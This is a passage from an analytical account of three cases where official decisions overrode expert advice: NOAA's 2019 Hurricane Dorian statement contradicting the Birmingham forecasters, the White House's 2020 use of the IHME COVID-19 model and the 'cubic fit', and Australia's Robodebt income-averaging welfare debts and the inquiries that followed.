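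The Hurricane Center publishes other maps instead. The best known shows a cone that should contain the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time, and Jacobs said that the cone never reached Alabama. Another map shows each place's chance of tropical-storm-force winds (at least 39 miles per hour) within five days. A program calculates these chances by generating a thousand variations on the official forecast, based on the errors of past forecasts, and counting how many bring such winds to each place.

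### The odds for Alabama

According to an email from Jacobs, some part of Alabama was on every one of these wind maps from advisory 15 to advisory 41, which NOAA dated from 28 August to 2 September, but the chance never exceeded 30%. On a map from 5 a.m. on 31 August, which Jacobs believed the president had seen before he tweeted, the chance was 5 to 20%. By the morning of 1 September, only a small part of the state still had any notable chance, and it was 5 to 10%. These were chances of a fairly modest wind of 39 miles per hour, which Jacobs called "just a windy day even if it was 100% chance" in a text to a colleague.

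The Birmingham forecasters had reasons to think the real chance was even lower. The odds had been falling from one advisory to the next. The same map gave part of Cuba the same chance as that part of Alabama, though Dorian would have had to turn due south to bring such winds there. One forecaster described the map as artificially symmetrical, since the two sides of a hurricane don't always carry the same risk. On conference calls, the Hurricane Center had also given the office information that pointed to no impact, and Alabama's emergency managers had stopped their briefings on Dorian the day before. For comparison, the office typically issues a watch when the chance of dangerous weather reaches 30 to 40%, and a warning at 50 to 60%.

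Read literally, though, the Birmingham tweet was too strong, because a 5% chance is not zero. Jacobs admitted that as a scientist he cringed a little at such wording, but he thought it didn't matter, because callers wanted to know whether they were in danger, and the Weather Service trains its forecasters to answer such questions plainly. The president's tweet was much further from the evidence, because a 5 to 10% chance of a windy day in one corner of Alabama does not support the claim that the state will "most likely" be hit hard.

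Jacobs nevertheless defended the president by defending a weaker claim. He told the National Security Council staff that the odds were small but "non-zero", and he later told Gustafson that Trump "technically wasn't wrong" to say that Alabama could see impacts. This is a fair reading of what Trump said at the midday briefing, but not of his earlier tweet.

### The statement of 6 September

On the evening of 5 September, Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, called and then emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, who was in Greece. Mulvaney wrote that the Weather Service seemed to have "intentionally contradicted the president", who wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both". He added, reasonably, that the forecasters could have said that Alabama was at slight risk, or no longer at risk. He also believed that Trump had tweeted about Alabama on the Saturday, when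 older maps were still current, but Gustafson found no such tweet. Ross offered an explanation, which did not satisfy Mulvaney.

Ross gave the task to Michael Walsh, his chief of staff and acting general counsel, who started texting NOAA at about 1 a.m. Washington time. Julie Roberts, NOAA's communications director and also a political appointee, testified that Walsh told her on the phone that night that jobs were on the line, perhaps in the Birmingham office or higher up. Walsh denied it.

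In the morning, Jacobs and Roberts met several Commerce officials at the department's headquarters. David Dewhirst, a department lawyer, typed the statement on his iPad. He told Gustafson that he had merely written down what others said, mostly Jacobs, but several people in the room described Dewhirst as the main author. He had saved no earlier drafts, so she could not check. Jacobs said that the first version he saw was inaccurate and harshly criticized the Birmingham office, and that he corrected the science. Jacobs, Roberts and two career press officers said they had asked to remove the criticism of Birmingham. Roberts recalled that someone, probably Dewhirst, answered that without it the statement "wouldn't meet the need". The department's officials remembered no objection. Nobody consulted the Birmingham forecasters or the head of the Weather Service.

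NOAA sent the statement to reporters at 4:45 p.m. on the day Dorian came ashore in North Carolina. It said the information given to the president had shown that tropical-storm-force winds "could impact Alabama", and that the Birmingham tweet "spoke in absolute terms that were inconsistent with probabilities from the best forecast products". It did not give the probabilities. It was unsigned because Roberts had refused to put her name to it.

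Lawyers with no training in meteorology could write the statement because each sentence had some support in the maps. A program makes the wind maps without human intervention, and the Weather Service employs forecasters partly to interpret them. The department used the program's output to overrule their interpretation, then published the result as NOAA's own view. This most resembles the edited finding in the solvent example, because a reader would have assumed that the agency's scientists agreed. It was much easier to expose, however, because the maps were public and the statement linked to them. Criticism began on Twitter within ten minutes.

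### Two investigations

NOAA's scientific integrity officer received four complaints. The American Institute of Physics reported that one came from Craig McLean, the agency's acting chief scientist, and another from Jane Lubchenco, a former head of NOAA. The officer asked the National Academy of Public Administration, an outside body, to investigate.

The academy's panel cleared NOAA's leaders of one allegation, about telling forecasters to pass press enquiries to headquarters, because this was normal during a big storm. But it found that Jacobs and Roberts had twice violated the code of ethics for science managers in NOAA's scientific integrity policy, first by failing to consult the Birmingham office and then by developing and issuing the statement. The panel found that they had acted "intentionally, knowingly, or in reckless disregard" of the policy, wording that covers quite different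 degrees of fault. It also concluded that the statement was "not based on science" and that senior Commerce officials appeared to have largely driven it, according to The Hill's *Report finds NOAA ‘sharpiegate’ statement ‘not based on science’ but political influence*.

Stephen Volz, who ran NOAA's satellite service, made the agency's final decision. *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct* (Volz, 2020) accepts all the findings, but notes in mitigation that Jacobs and Roberts had thought the statement a bad idea and had twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham. It makes ten recommendations, including more training, a clearer right for scientists to review statements based on their work, and a scientific integrity policy for the Commerce Department. None penalises anyone, and McLean said he regretted that Jacobs faced no punishment. NOAA's scientific integrity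 policy bound only its own people, so the panel could not rule on the conduct of the Commerce and White House officials who had asked for the statement, and it had no access to many of them.

Gustafson had more access, and her office interviewed 26 people, including Ross. She did not judge whether the statement was scientifically accurate or whether anyone had broken NOAA's policy. She concluded that the department had required NOAA to issue the statement, and that Walsh and Dewhirst bore "significant, although not full, responsibility". She found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire Jacobs, but she thought it reasonable for him to infer that his job depended on obeying the White House, since the president could dismiss him without giving a reason. She also found that Roberts had deleted text messages about the episode from her work phone, and did not believe her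 explanation. Gustafson proposed no penalties.

In a memorandum of 1 July 2020, she complained that the department was holding up publication of her report with "amorphous claims of privilege", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Raises Concern Over Halted Hurricane Dorian IG Report* (2020). The report came out eight days later, and officials disputed its findings, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report details political pressure in Sharpiegate* recorded.

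### The officials' defence

Walsh and Dewhirst argued that a weather agency must be accurate. Walsh said he had "a tough time" accepting that the rules should change with the kind of message NOAA sends. The argument has some merit, because people may stop trusting forecasters who often round small risks down to zero. But the department applied the rule to only one tweet. Jacobs said that other accounts, possibly including other forecast offices, had posted similar messages about Dorian, and nobody corrected those. The department also did not correct the president, whose tweet was much less accurate. The department's own policy director told Gustafson that the statement had to "tilt" slightly against Birmingham because the press had tilted the story against Trump, and that in a neutral world NOAA would not have needed to issue it.

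Jacobs denied violating the policy. He told Gustafson he could have resigned, refused to issue the statement and perhaps lost his job, or stayed and made the statement less bad. He stayed because he expected the department to put out something harsher without him, and he said he would do the same again. He may well have been right about the department, but his help also made the statement easier to approve. Ross said he had relied on Jacobs's assurance that the statement was fine from a meteorologist's perspective.

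### What happened to the people involved

The Birmingham forecasters kept their jobs. On 9 September 2019 the director of the Weather Service praised them at a meteorologists' conference in Alabama, where they received a standing ovation. Jacobs told the same conference the next day that he fully supported their good intentions. Roberts moved to another part of the Commerce Department in December, before the panel finished its work, and Dewhirst had left the department by the time Gustafson reported.

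Trump nominated Jacobs to be NOAA's permanent head in January 2020. A Senate committee approved him that May, two months after the panel completed its report, but the full Senate never voted, and he left office with Trump in January 2021. Trump nominated him again in February 2025. The Senate confirmed him on 7 October, and he took over as head of NOAA in November.

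## The IHME epidemic model in Washington, 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) is a research centre at the University of Washington in Seattle. On 26 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it released a model that forecast deaths and the demand for hospital beds and ventilators in every US state for the next four months. The university said in a launch statement that its medical school, other hospitals and state governments had asked when COVID-19 would overwhelm them. Within days the White House was citing the model on television.

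The forecasters who tracked Hurricane Dorian could check their methods against many past storms, but IHME had much less evidence to use because only Wuhan, China, had been through a large COVID-19 outbreak and ended it.

### A bell curve fitted to deaths

IHME's first estimate was 81,114 US deaths over four months, with a range of 38,242 to 162,106. Its researchers worked from recorded deaths because many states were testing too few people for case counts to be reliable. They assumed that total deaths in each place would follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. The researchers behind *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey* used a similar approach and give the formula for the S-curve. The daily deaths it implies form a bell:

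deaths on day *t* = (*pα*/√π) × exp(−*α*²(*t* − *β*)²)

Here *p* is the eventual total, *β* is the day of the peak, and *α* determines how sharply deaths rise and fall. A program searched for the values that best matched the deaths so far. Most states had too few deaths in March to estimate the date of the peak from their own data. The program therefore also used data from elsewhere, above all from Wuhan, and adjusted for how quickly each state had closed schools and businesses and restricted movement. IHME assumed that states that had not yet taken these measures would do so within a week and would keep them in place.

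The formula always predicts that daily deaths will eventually fall, because it lowers their growth rate by the same amount each day. If deaths are growing by about 20% a day and ten days later by about 10%, the formula predicts that they will stop growing after another ten days and be shrinking by about 10% a day ten days after that. The bell curve is also symmetrical, so the formula predicts about 1,000 more deaths for a state that has had 1,000 by its peak. The program could move the peak or change its height, but it could not predict a long plateau or a second wave, because a single bell curve has neither.

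Most other epidemic models simulate transmission, so whether their projected deaths fall depends on what people do. They divide the population into people who can catch the virus, people who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered or died, and calculate how many move from one group to the next each day. If 3% of a state has had the virus and each infected person infects 0.8 others under a lockdown, the outbreak shrinks. If the lockdown ends and that figure rises to 1.3, the outbreak grows again, because 97% of the population can still catch the virus.

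IHME's researchers objected that these models typically assume everyone mixes at random, and that many implied millions of American deaths because they left out how people and governments react to an epidemic. The criticism was fair for the simplest models, but modellers can build distancing into a transmission model, and several teams had done so.

*Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) urged policymakers to be careful with IHME's projections, which it said had "no epidemiologic basis". Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University were more specific in *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, noting that the method was poorly suited to slow declines and resurgences. Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, told KQED in April that his team was becoming more confident that places outside the United States were a good guide to the shape of the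 curve.

### The model at the White House

On 29 March, President Trump, who had hoped to reopen the country by Easter, extended the federal distancing guidelines to 30 April. According to the White House transcript, he said that the peak in deaths was "likely to hit in two weeks", and repeated it so that people would remember. Deborah Birx, the physician who coordinated the coronavirus task force, said that her team had reviewed 12 models and then built its own from reported cases. The team learned only afterwards that IHME had "ended up at the same numbers".

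Two days later Birx presented both kinds of model. Drawing on work at Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial College London, she said that 1.5 to 2.2 million Americans would die without countermeasures and 100,000 to 200,000 with them. The White House's published range went up to 240,000. Leading forecasters whose research the White House had used did not dispute that range but were mystified by it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Experts, Trump’s advisers doubt White House’s 240,000 coronavirus deaths estimate* (2020). Birx then showed IHME's curve, which she said gave the most detail about timing. She warned that it "assumes full mitigation", according to the White House transcript. She also wrongly said it was modelled "from cases up", when IHME had used deaths.

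Full mitigation required more than the president was asking for. KCUR (2020) reported that IHME assumed strict statewide rules until 1 June, a month after the federal guidelines were due to expire, and that some governors had issued no such rules.

IHME's results were easy to present. A president who asks people to stay at home for another month has to tell them when things will get better, and the transmission models offered only scenarios that depended on what people did next. IHME gave a peak date and a death total for the country and each state, and updated them regularly. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) showed how exact the forecasts looked, with 2,271 deaths and a shortage of 61,509 hospital beds predicted for 15 April. The range for the bed shortage in IHME's first release, about 8,000 to 251,000, would have been much less useful in a presentation.

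The administration also used the total to judge its own performance. Trump said on 29 March that if the country held deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000, "we all, together, have done a very good job". On 8 April, CNN's *The Situation Room* (2020) reported that the model's forecast had dropped from 80,000 deaths to 60,000. The new forecast was well below the range Trump had described as a success.

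### How often the forecasts missed

A 95% prediction interval should contain the true number about 95 times in 100. IHME published such intervals for daily deaths in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. If the intervals were accurate, the actual death count should have fallen outside them in two or three of these 51 places on a typical day, or in about 10 of 204 forecasts over four days.

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared the forecasts with the deaths that Johns Hopkins recorded. On the four days from 30 March to 2 April, the next day's deaths fell outside the forecast interval in 73%, 67%, 76% and 51% of places, or 136 of 204 forecasts in total. The table gives their figures for those days and for some later versions of the model.

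| Next-day forecast for | Deaths inside the interval | Deaths below it | Deaths above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

The forecasts were mostly too high on 30 March and mostly too low a day later, so a correction in one direction would not have fixed them. States reported deaths irregularly, and IHME's researchers said they cared more about the general trend than any single day's count. An interval around a trend can be narrower than one around daily counts, which explains some of the misses. But a hospital has to treat the patients who actually arrive, as Marchant and colleagues argued, and an interval that covers only the trend understates the hospital's risk. Misses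 in different states on the same day may also share a cause, so the 204 forecasts amount to fewer independent tests than they seem to, but 136 misses is still far more than the 10 expected.

After IHME's revisions in April, far more of the actual death counts fell within the forecast intervals, mainly because the intervals were much wider. The central forecasts did not improve and may have become slightly worse. Very wide intervals can easily achieve full coverage without being useful. An interval from zero to 1,000 deaths, for example, would have been right for almost every state. The major revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, and coverage fell to 45%. For 4 May, three days ahead, it was only 23%, and most of the forecasts that missed were too high.

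This test covered forecasts a few days ahead, so it gives little direct evidence about the summer total. Still, it was possible only because IHME published its forecasts as it made them. Birx's team seems never to have published its own model in a form that outsiders could test.

### IHME's defence and its new method

The total was also too low. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, puts the projection at about 60,000 deaths by the end of May and the actual number at 107,000. He nevertheless defends the model, and discloses that he has been a visiting fellow at IHME and has written with its director, Christopher Murray. He considers the model a conditional projection of what would happen if every state imposed strict distancing until the end of May, a condition IHME had put in the heading of its web page. Since the country did not meet that condition, he argues, the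 death toll can't prove the model wrong, and if the model was accurate, the failure to distance led to about 47,000 more deaths by the end of May. He concludes that the White House misused the model by citing it to support much shorter and looser measures.

Schroeder is right about the heading, but IHME did not consistently treat its numbers as conditional. He quotes Murray's answer to critics, "We were willing to make a forecast", and notes that Murray expressed surprise at how few states had adopted the measures. The model's April updates also named periods when states could ease some restrictions, according to Quartz's *What the IHME COVID-19 model can and can't tell the US*. A governor could easily take those periods as advice on when to reopen.

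On 4 May, IHME almost doubled its forecast, from 72,433 deaths by early August to more than 134,000. GeekWire noted that even the lower end of the new interval, 95,092 to 242,890, was well above the previous estimate. Murray told reporters that the main reason was the "premature relaxation of social distancing" in many states, according to KFF Health News' *Internal Trump Administration Model Projects Deaths Nearly Doubling As States Relax Restrictions*. Mobile phone data showed that Americans were going out more. But one of his modellers gave CNN another reason in an interview that KVIA published: deaths in many places had stayed near their peak for longer, and then fallen more slowly, than in Wuhan, Italy and Spain.

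The modeller's explanation is more damaging, because it means the model's bell curve had the wrong shape. It also fits the timing better. Deaths from COVID-19 usually come weeks after infection, and the country had already recorded 67,682 deaths by 3 May. Nearly all of those who died must have been infected before any state relaxed its rules. Reopening therefore could not account for the excess over 60,000, although late or weak lockdowns could still account for some of it, as Schroeder's defence requires.

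IHME changed its method at the same time. The new version combined the fitted death curve with a transmission model that took account of mobility, testing and temperature. IHME said this let it predict a resurgence if states lifted more restrictions. The institute replaced this version too after 26 May, according to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Forecasting improved that year. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied seven global models and found a median error of 7 to 13% at six weeks for those released in October. Murray and other IHME staff co-wrote the paper, so they were partly assessing their own work.

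### The "cubic fit"

Meanwhile, a small White House team built its own model to guide the response. Its leader, Kevin Hassett, was an economist who had chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers and had no background in infectious disease. The Washington Post reported in early May that his "cubic model" showed deaths falling to almost zero by 15 May, and that officials were using it alongside IHME's in decisions about reopening. Mother Jones' *Lying With Statistics, COVID-19 Edition* (2020) and StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020) quote the Post's report.

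On 5 May the Council tweeted a chart of daily deaths with several IHME curves and a line labelled "cubic fit" that dropped to about zero in mid-May. A cubic is a formula with terms up to the third power of time, and its graph can go up, down and up again, or the reverse. The formula does not account for how infection spreads. If the Council fitted it to the logarithm of deaths, which would have kept the line from dropping below zero, its curve was similar to IHME's, because the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola and a cubic has just one more term. A cubic fit can follow past data quite well, but beyond the last data point the cubic term soon dominates, and small fluctuations in the data can send the line steeply up or down.

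The Council said that the line came from a "curve-fitting exercise to summarize COVID-19's observed trajectory", and that fitting a curve can make irregular data easier to see (tweet reproduced in Balloon Juice, 2020). Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020) reports that Hassett acknowledged using a basic Excel function. The line continued into the future, on the same axes as real forecasts. The Council's explanation would be reasonable if the line had stopped at the last recorded death. The chart also included old IHME curves with lower totals than the latest one, and Vice noted that these made the cubic look less out of place.

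Jason Furman, who had chaired the Council under President Obama, called the chart possibly the lowest point in its 74-year history. The Council's side disparaged Furman's record in reply, but also made the substantive point that Hassett had merely compared existing forecasts with new data. On 15 May, the day the line had reached roughly zero, the country reported 1,491 deaths, according to Just the Social Facts' *What Were They Thinking* (2020).

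A much gloomier projection, of 3,000 deaths a day, was also circulating inside the government. WABE's *Trump Administration Document And Its 3,000 Deaths A Day Scenario* reports that a White House spokesman said it had not come from the White House or gone through interagency vetting, and that Justin Lessler, an epidemiologist who had worked on it, explained that it was unfinished. The White House was therefore right to be cautious about it, and would have been equally right to be cautious about the cubic.

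### Did the model change any decisions?

Models probably affected the decision of 29 March to extend the guidelines, which went against what Trump had wanted. That day he said he had just heard the figure of 2.2 million deaths for the first time. But that figure came from transmission models, and according to Birx, her team had reached its own numbers before it knew of IHME's. IHME's curve therefore seems to have confirmed the case for the extension and supplied the peak date.

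The model may have made officials bolder about reopening, though this is harder to establish. Politico reported that Trump "latched onto" the forecast of 60,000 deaths (quoted in KFF Health News, *Administration Latched Onto Model That Predicted Far Rosier Outbreak Outcome*). A longer extract from the report in Hot Air's *How overly optimistic modeling distorted Trump team's coronavirus response* (2020) adds that the lower forecast gave the administration and some governors the confidence to propose reopening by summer. The New York Times later found that the president's aides had relied on Birx for optimistic assessments (summarised in Ravitch, *Trump's Disastrous Abdication of Leadership Role in Confronting Pandemic*, 2020).

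Trump had already talked about reopening by Easter before IHME released its model. The Washington Post reported, according to KFF Health News' *A Story Of Desperation And Dysfunction*, that in late March he was impatient to reopen the economy and wanted data to justify it. He also had other numbers to choose from. Birx said on 3 May that the task force's projections had "always been between 100,000 and 240,000" deaths, according to The Week's *Trump's rosy COVID-19 predictions*. If so, the president spent much of April citing a figure well below his own task force's range. Rocco, in *Trump's fight over COVID-19 numbers*, suggests that the variety of American models may have let officials pick whichever estimate suited them politically.

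The forecast therefore more likely provided cover for the push to reopen than caused it, but the evidence does not rule out that it also changed the timing. Much of what outsiders know about the private discussions comes from journalists' interviews, and participants in a failed policy have reasons to blame a model or to deny relying on one. Governors, who imposed and lifted most of the binding restrictions, had their own advisers and pressures. Nobody can know what they or the president would have done in April if IHME's forecast had stayed at 80,000.

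## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt is the name Australians use for a scheme that billed people who had received welfare payments from the government. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and had several official names, including Online Compliance Intervention. Officials compared people's tax records with the earnings they had reported, and demanded money back if the two did not seem to match. This calculation was far simpler than IHME's forecasts, but the government used it to send bills directly, whereas White House officials could quote the forecasts or ignore them.

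Despite its nickname, Robodebt used no machine learning, unlike the risk-scoring software in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. It applied a simple rule that a clerk could have worked out with a calculator. Officials overrode advice that was mainly legal and statistical. Lawyers and policy staff had warned that the calculation did not follow the law and would get some debts wrong. Most of the people who set these warnings aside were also career staff, though they worked for ministers who wanted savings.

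### Turning a year's pay into fortnights

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight, so that she gets help when she needs it. The tax office knew only what each employer had paid her over a longer period, often the whole financial year from July to June. The Robodebt program divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging or smoothing. If the result was high enough to reduce her benefit, and she had reported less, the program recorded an overpayment.

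Suppose a student lives on benefits from July to December, finishes her course, and starts a job in January that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. By the end of June she has worked 13 fortnights and earned A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose also that her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 in that fortnight (the real rules were more complicated).

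| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$50 | not claimed |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing. But the averaged figures imply that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a bill for A$5,850. The government could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435.

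The errors don't cancel out, because averaging moves half her pay from months when she claimed nothing into months when she claimed benefit. They would have cancelled out if she had claimed all year and each extra dollar had always reduced her benefit by 50 cents. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the later public inquiry, made a similar point about students in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He had warned about averaging in 2017, when he thought officials "can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

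### The work that moved to the claimant

The Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits through its Centrelink offices, and the Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and legislation. Human Services had compared its files with tax records for years, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

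Robodebt removed most of this work. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission (Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry), described the change in her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Human Services now treated the averaged tax figure as proof of the debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department still had the power to question employers, but it left the recipient to find the evidence.

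Many people could not produce the payslips they needed. The scheme went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed or refused to help. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Even an accurate reply could hurt the recipient. If the student logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, nobody warned her that the program would then average it.

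In September 2016, Human Services started sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed about that many files in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### The warnings of 2014

Human Services staff developed the idea in 2014, and not all of them thought it was unlawful. In October one of them, Michelle Enchong, concluded that a section of the Act allowed averaging, although it went against existing policy. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report of a later investigation into six people involved, includes her summary among many internal documents.

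Social Services objected more firmly. On 7 November David Mason, an acting director in its means-testing branch, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and could produce incorrect debts. He couldn't see how the government would defend decisions based on it in court, particularly when it had the power to ask employers for the facts. He also advised that the department could not let an averaged debt "reach a tribunal". On 18 December Simon Jordan, one of the department's lawyers, advised in a single sentence that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

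In November, a Social Services official assured colleagues that they would "take this off the table" once the legal advice came, but nobody told Human Services before Christmas. Two other officials later testified that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad it made them want to swear, but they hadn't said so in their October meetings with Human Services. Human Services staff seem to have taken the polite reception as encouragement.

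Human Services also had its own statistical reason to suspect that averaging overcharged people. When its staff tried the method on past records, it increased debts by 13.06%, but a neutral way of filling gaps in the data should not raise the total much. The planners listed the figure among their assumptions. In a December draft of the proposal, they ticked a box to confirm that someone had assessed the legal risk, and answered "no" to whether the proposal needed legislation. The investigators found no evidence that any of the department's lawyers had seen the draft.

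Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for the proposal, expected it to save nearly A$1 billion over four years. When a colleague emailed Social Services an analysis of the tax data in October, Withnell complained that "now we have given away control of it!" and the colleague withdrew the email.

### What ministers were told

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014 and soon asked Human Services for ways to protect welfare spending, especially from fraud. In January he told an interviewer that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". That month, Human Services told its own minister, Marise Payne, that averaging might require a change in the law, according to LSJ, a legal magazine.

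Human Services put the proposal to both ministers on 12 February, with estimated savings of A$1.2 billion. It reported Social Services' advice that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative", quoted in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*. Morrison signed on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

By 3 March, the warning had disappeared. In the version for Cabinet, officials wrote that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the government assessed income. They did not mention averaging. They still planned 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings, A$1.1 billion, had barely changed. Holmes therefore did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the scheme had dropped averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

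As with Plan B, the government could have openly asked the legislature to change the law. But Parliament would have had to retrospectively rewrite the rules under which people had already received and spent their benefits, and Holmes thought this would certainly have met opposition. She blamed the haste and the indifference to legality on public servants' eagerness "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Officials knew which answer would be welcome, so politicians did not need to order anyone to remove a legal warning.

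### Critics, lawyers and the Ombudsman

Around Christmas 2016, newspapers carried many stories about people whose debts were plainly wrong, some of whom had first heard about the debt from a debt collector. One story was about a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the Minister for Human Services explaining how averaging produced errors. Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed, but Holmes pointed out that it had, because officers no longer gathered the evidence.

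The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services obtained new advice from one of its lawyers that Human Services could use averaging "as a last resort" when a recipient had not supplied information. The lawyer cited no statute or case, and Holmes found that pressure from others had influenced the advice. Officials at first gave the Ombudsman only this document. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion but claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures, which the original proposal had also allowed.

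The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers and officials then cited his report whenever someone criticised the scheme, which helped them avoid blame.

Dissent inside Human Services had little effect. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer there, testified that he had raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). Holmes called the departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get".

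People with debts could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those individual cases but kept using the method on everyone else. It did not appeal the rulings, and for a long time it did not pass them to Social Services as it should have. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 a private law firm, Clayton Utz, advised Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging tax data to determine entitlement was not permissible. The department never had the opinion finalised and did not act on it.

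Two Federal Court lawsuits ended the practice. In the first, *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case, but also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the exact period in question. Mason had raised essentially the same objection almost five years earlier. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. It then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

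### The cost and the settlements

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for the Royal Commission, estimated that the government had raised debts against about 433,000 people. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and to cancel debts that Holmes put at A$1.751 billion. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but nobody could tell how many from averaged figures.

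*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* reports the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme also cost the government a net A$565 million. That figure includes the expense of running the scheme and winding it back, but not the distress it caused.

The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and claimants received about A$112 million in further compensation in 2022. Their lawyers appealed in 2024 because the settlement did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, plus up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.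 SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be about A$3,800.

### Two inquiries and the officials' answers

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. The Commission declined to investigate in 2024, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. The Commission reconsidered after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest.

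Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the new investigation and published her findings in March 2026. She found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Kilgour did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to her investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial.

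She cleared the other four of corruption. They included Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, whom Holmes had accused of knowingly helping to mislead Cabinet and of telling the consultants PwC not to deliver a critical report. Campbell told the investigators that she did not recall hearing that Social Services had dropped its demand for legislation. PwC gave them eight documents, none of which recorded an instruction to leave the report unfinished.

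Morrison was one of four people cleared, along with Campbell and the officials Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) wrote that departmental staff had conceived the scheme and given ministers wrong advice, and that he had left the portfolio before it began. He quoted Kilgour's conclusion that he, like other ministers, "was expected to rely on the advice of his department". He also blamed Social Services for withholding its advice that the scheme needed legislation.

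His defence is strong on honesty. The scheme was in one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio, and a minister could honestly assume that his departments had solved a legal problem when they stopped mentioning it. His complaint about withheld advice is weaker. He may never have seen the 2014 opinions, but the document he signed in February included their practical conclusion. He could have asked what had happened to the legislation before the Cabinet committee met less than five weeks later. Kilgour had to decide whether he had acted corruptly, and failing to ask is not corruption.

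Morrison also said that the investigation had vindicated his evidence about a long-standing practice of averaging. Kilgour did find that officers had used averaging as a last resort when a thorough examination left them without enough information. By the Solicitor-General's reasoning, some of those older debts were probably unsound too. But in those cases an officer had first looked for the real figures, whereas Robodebt applied averaging to three-quarters of the people in the online system.

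### New safeguards

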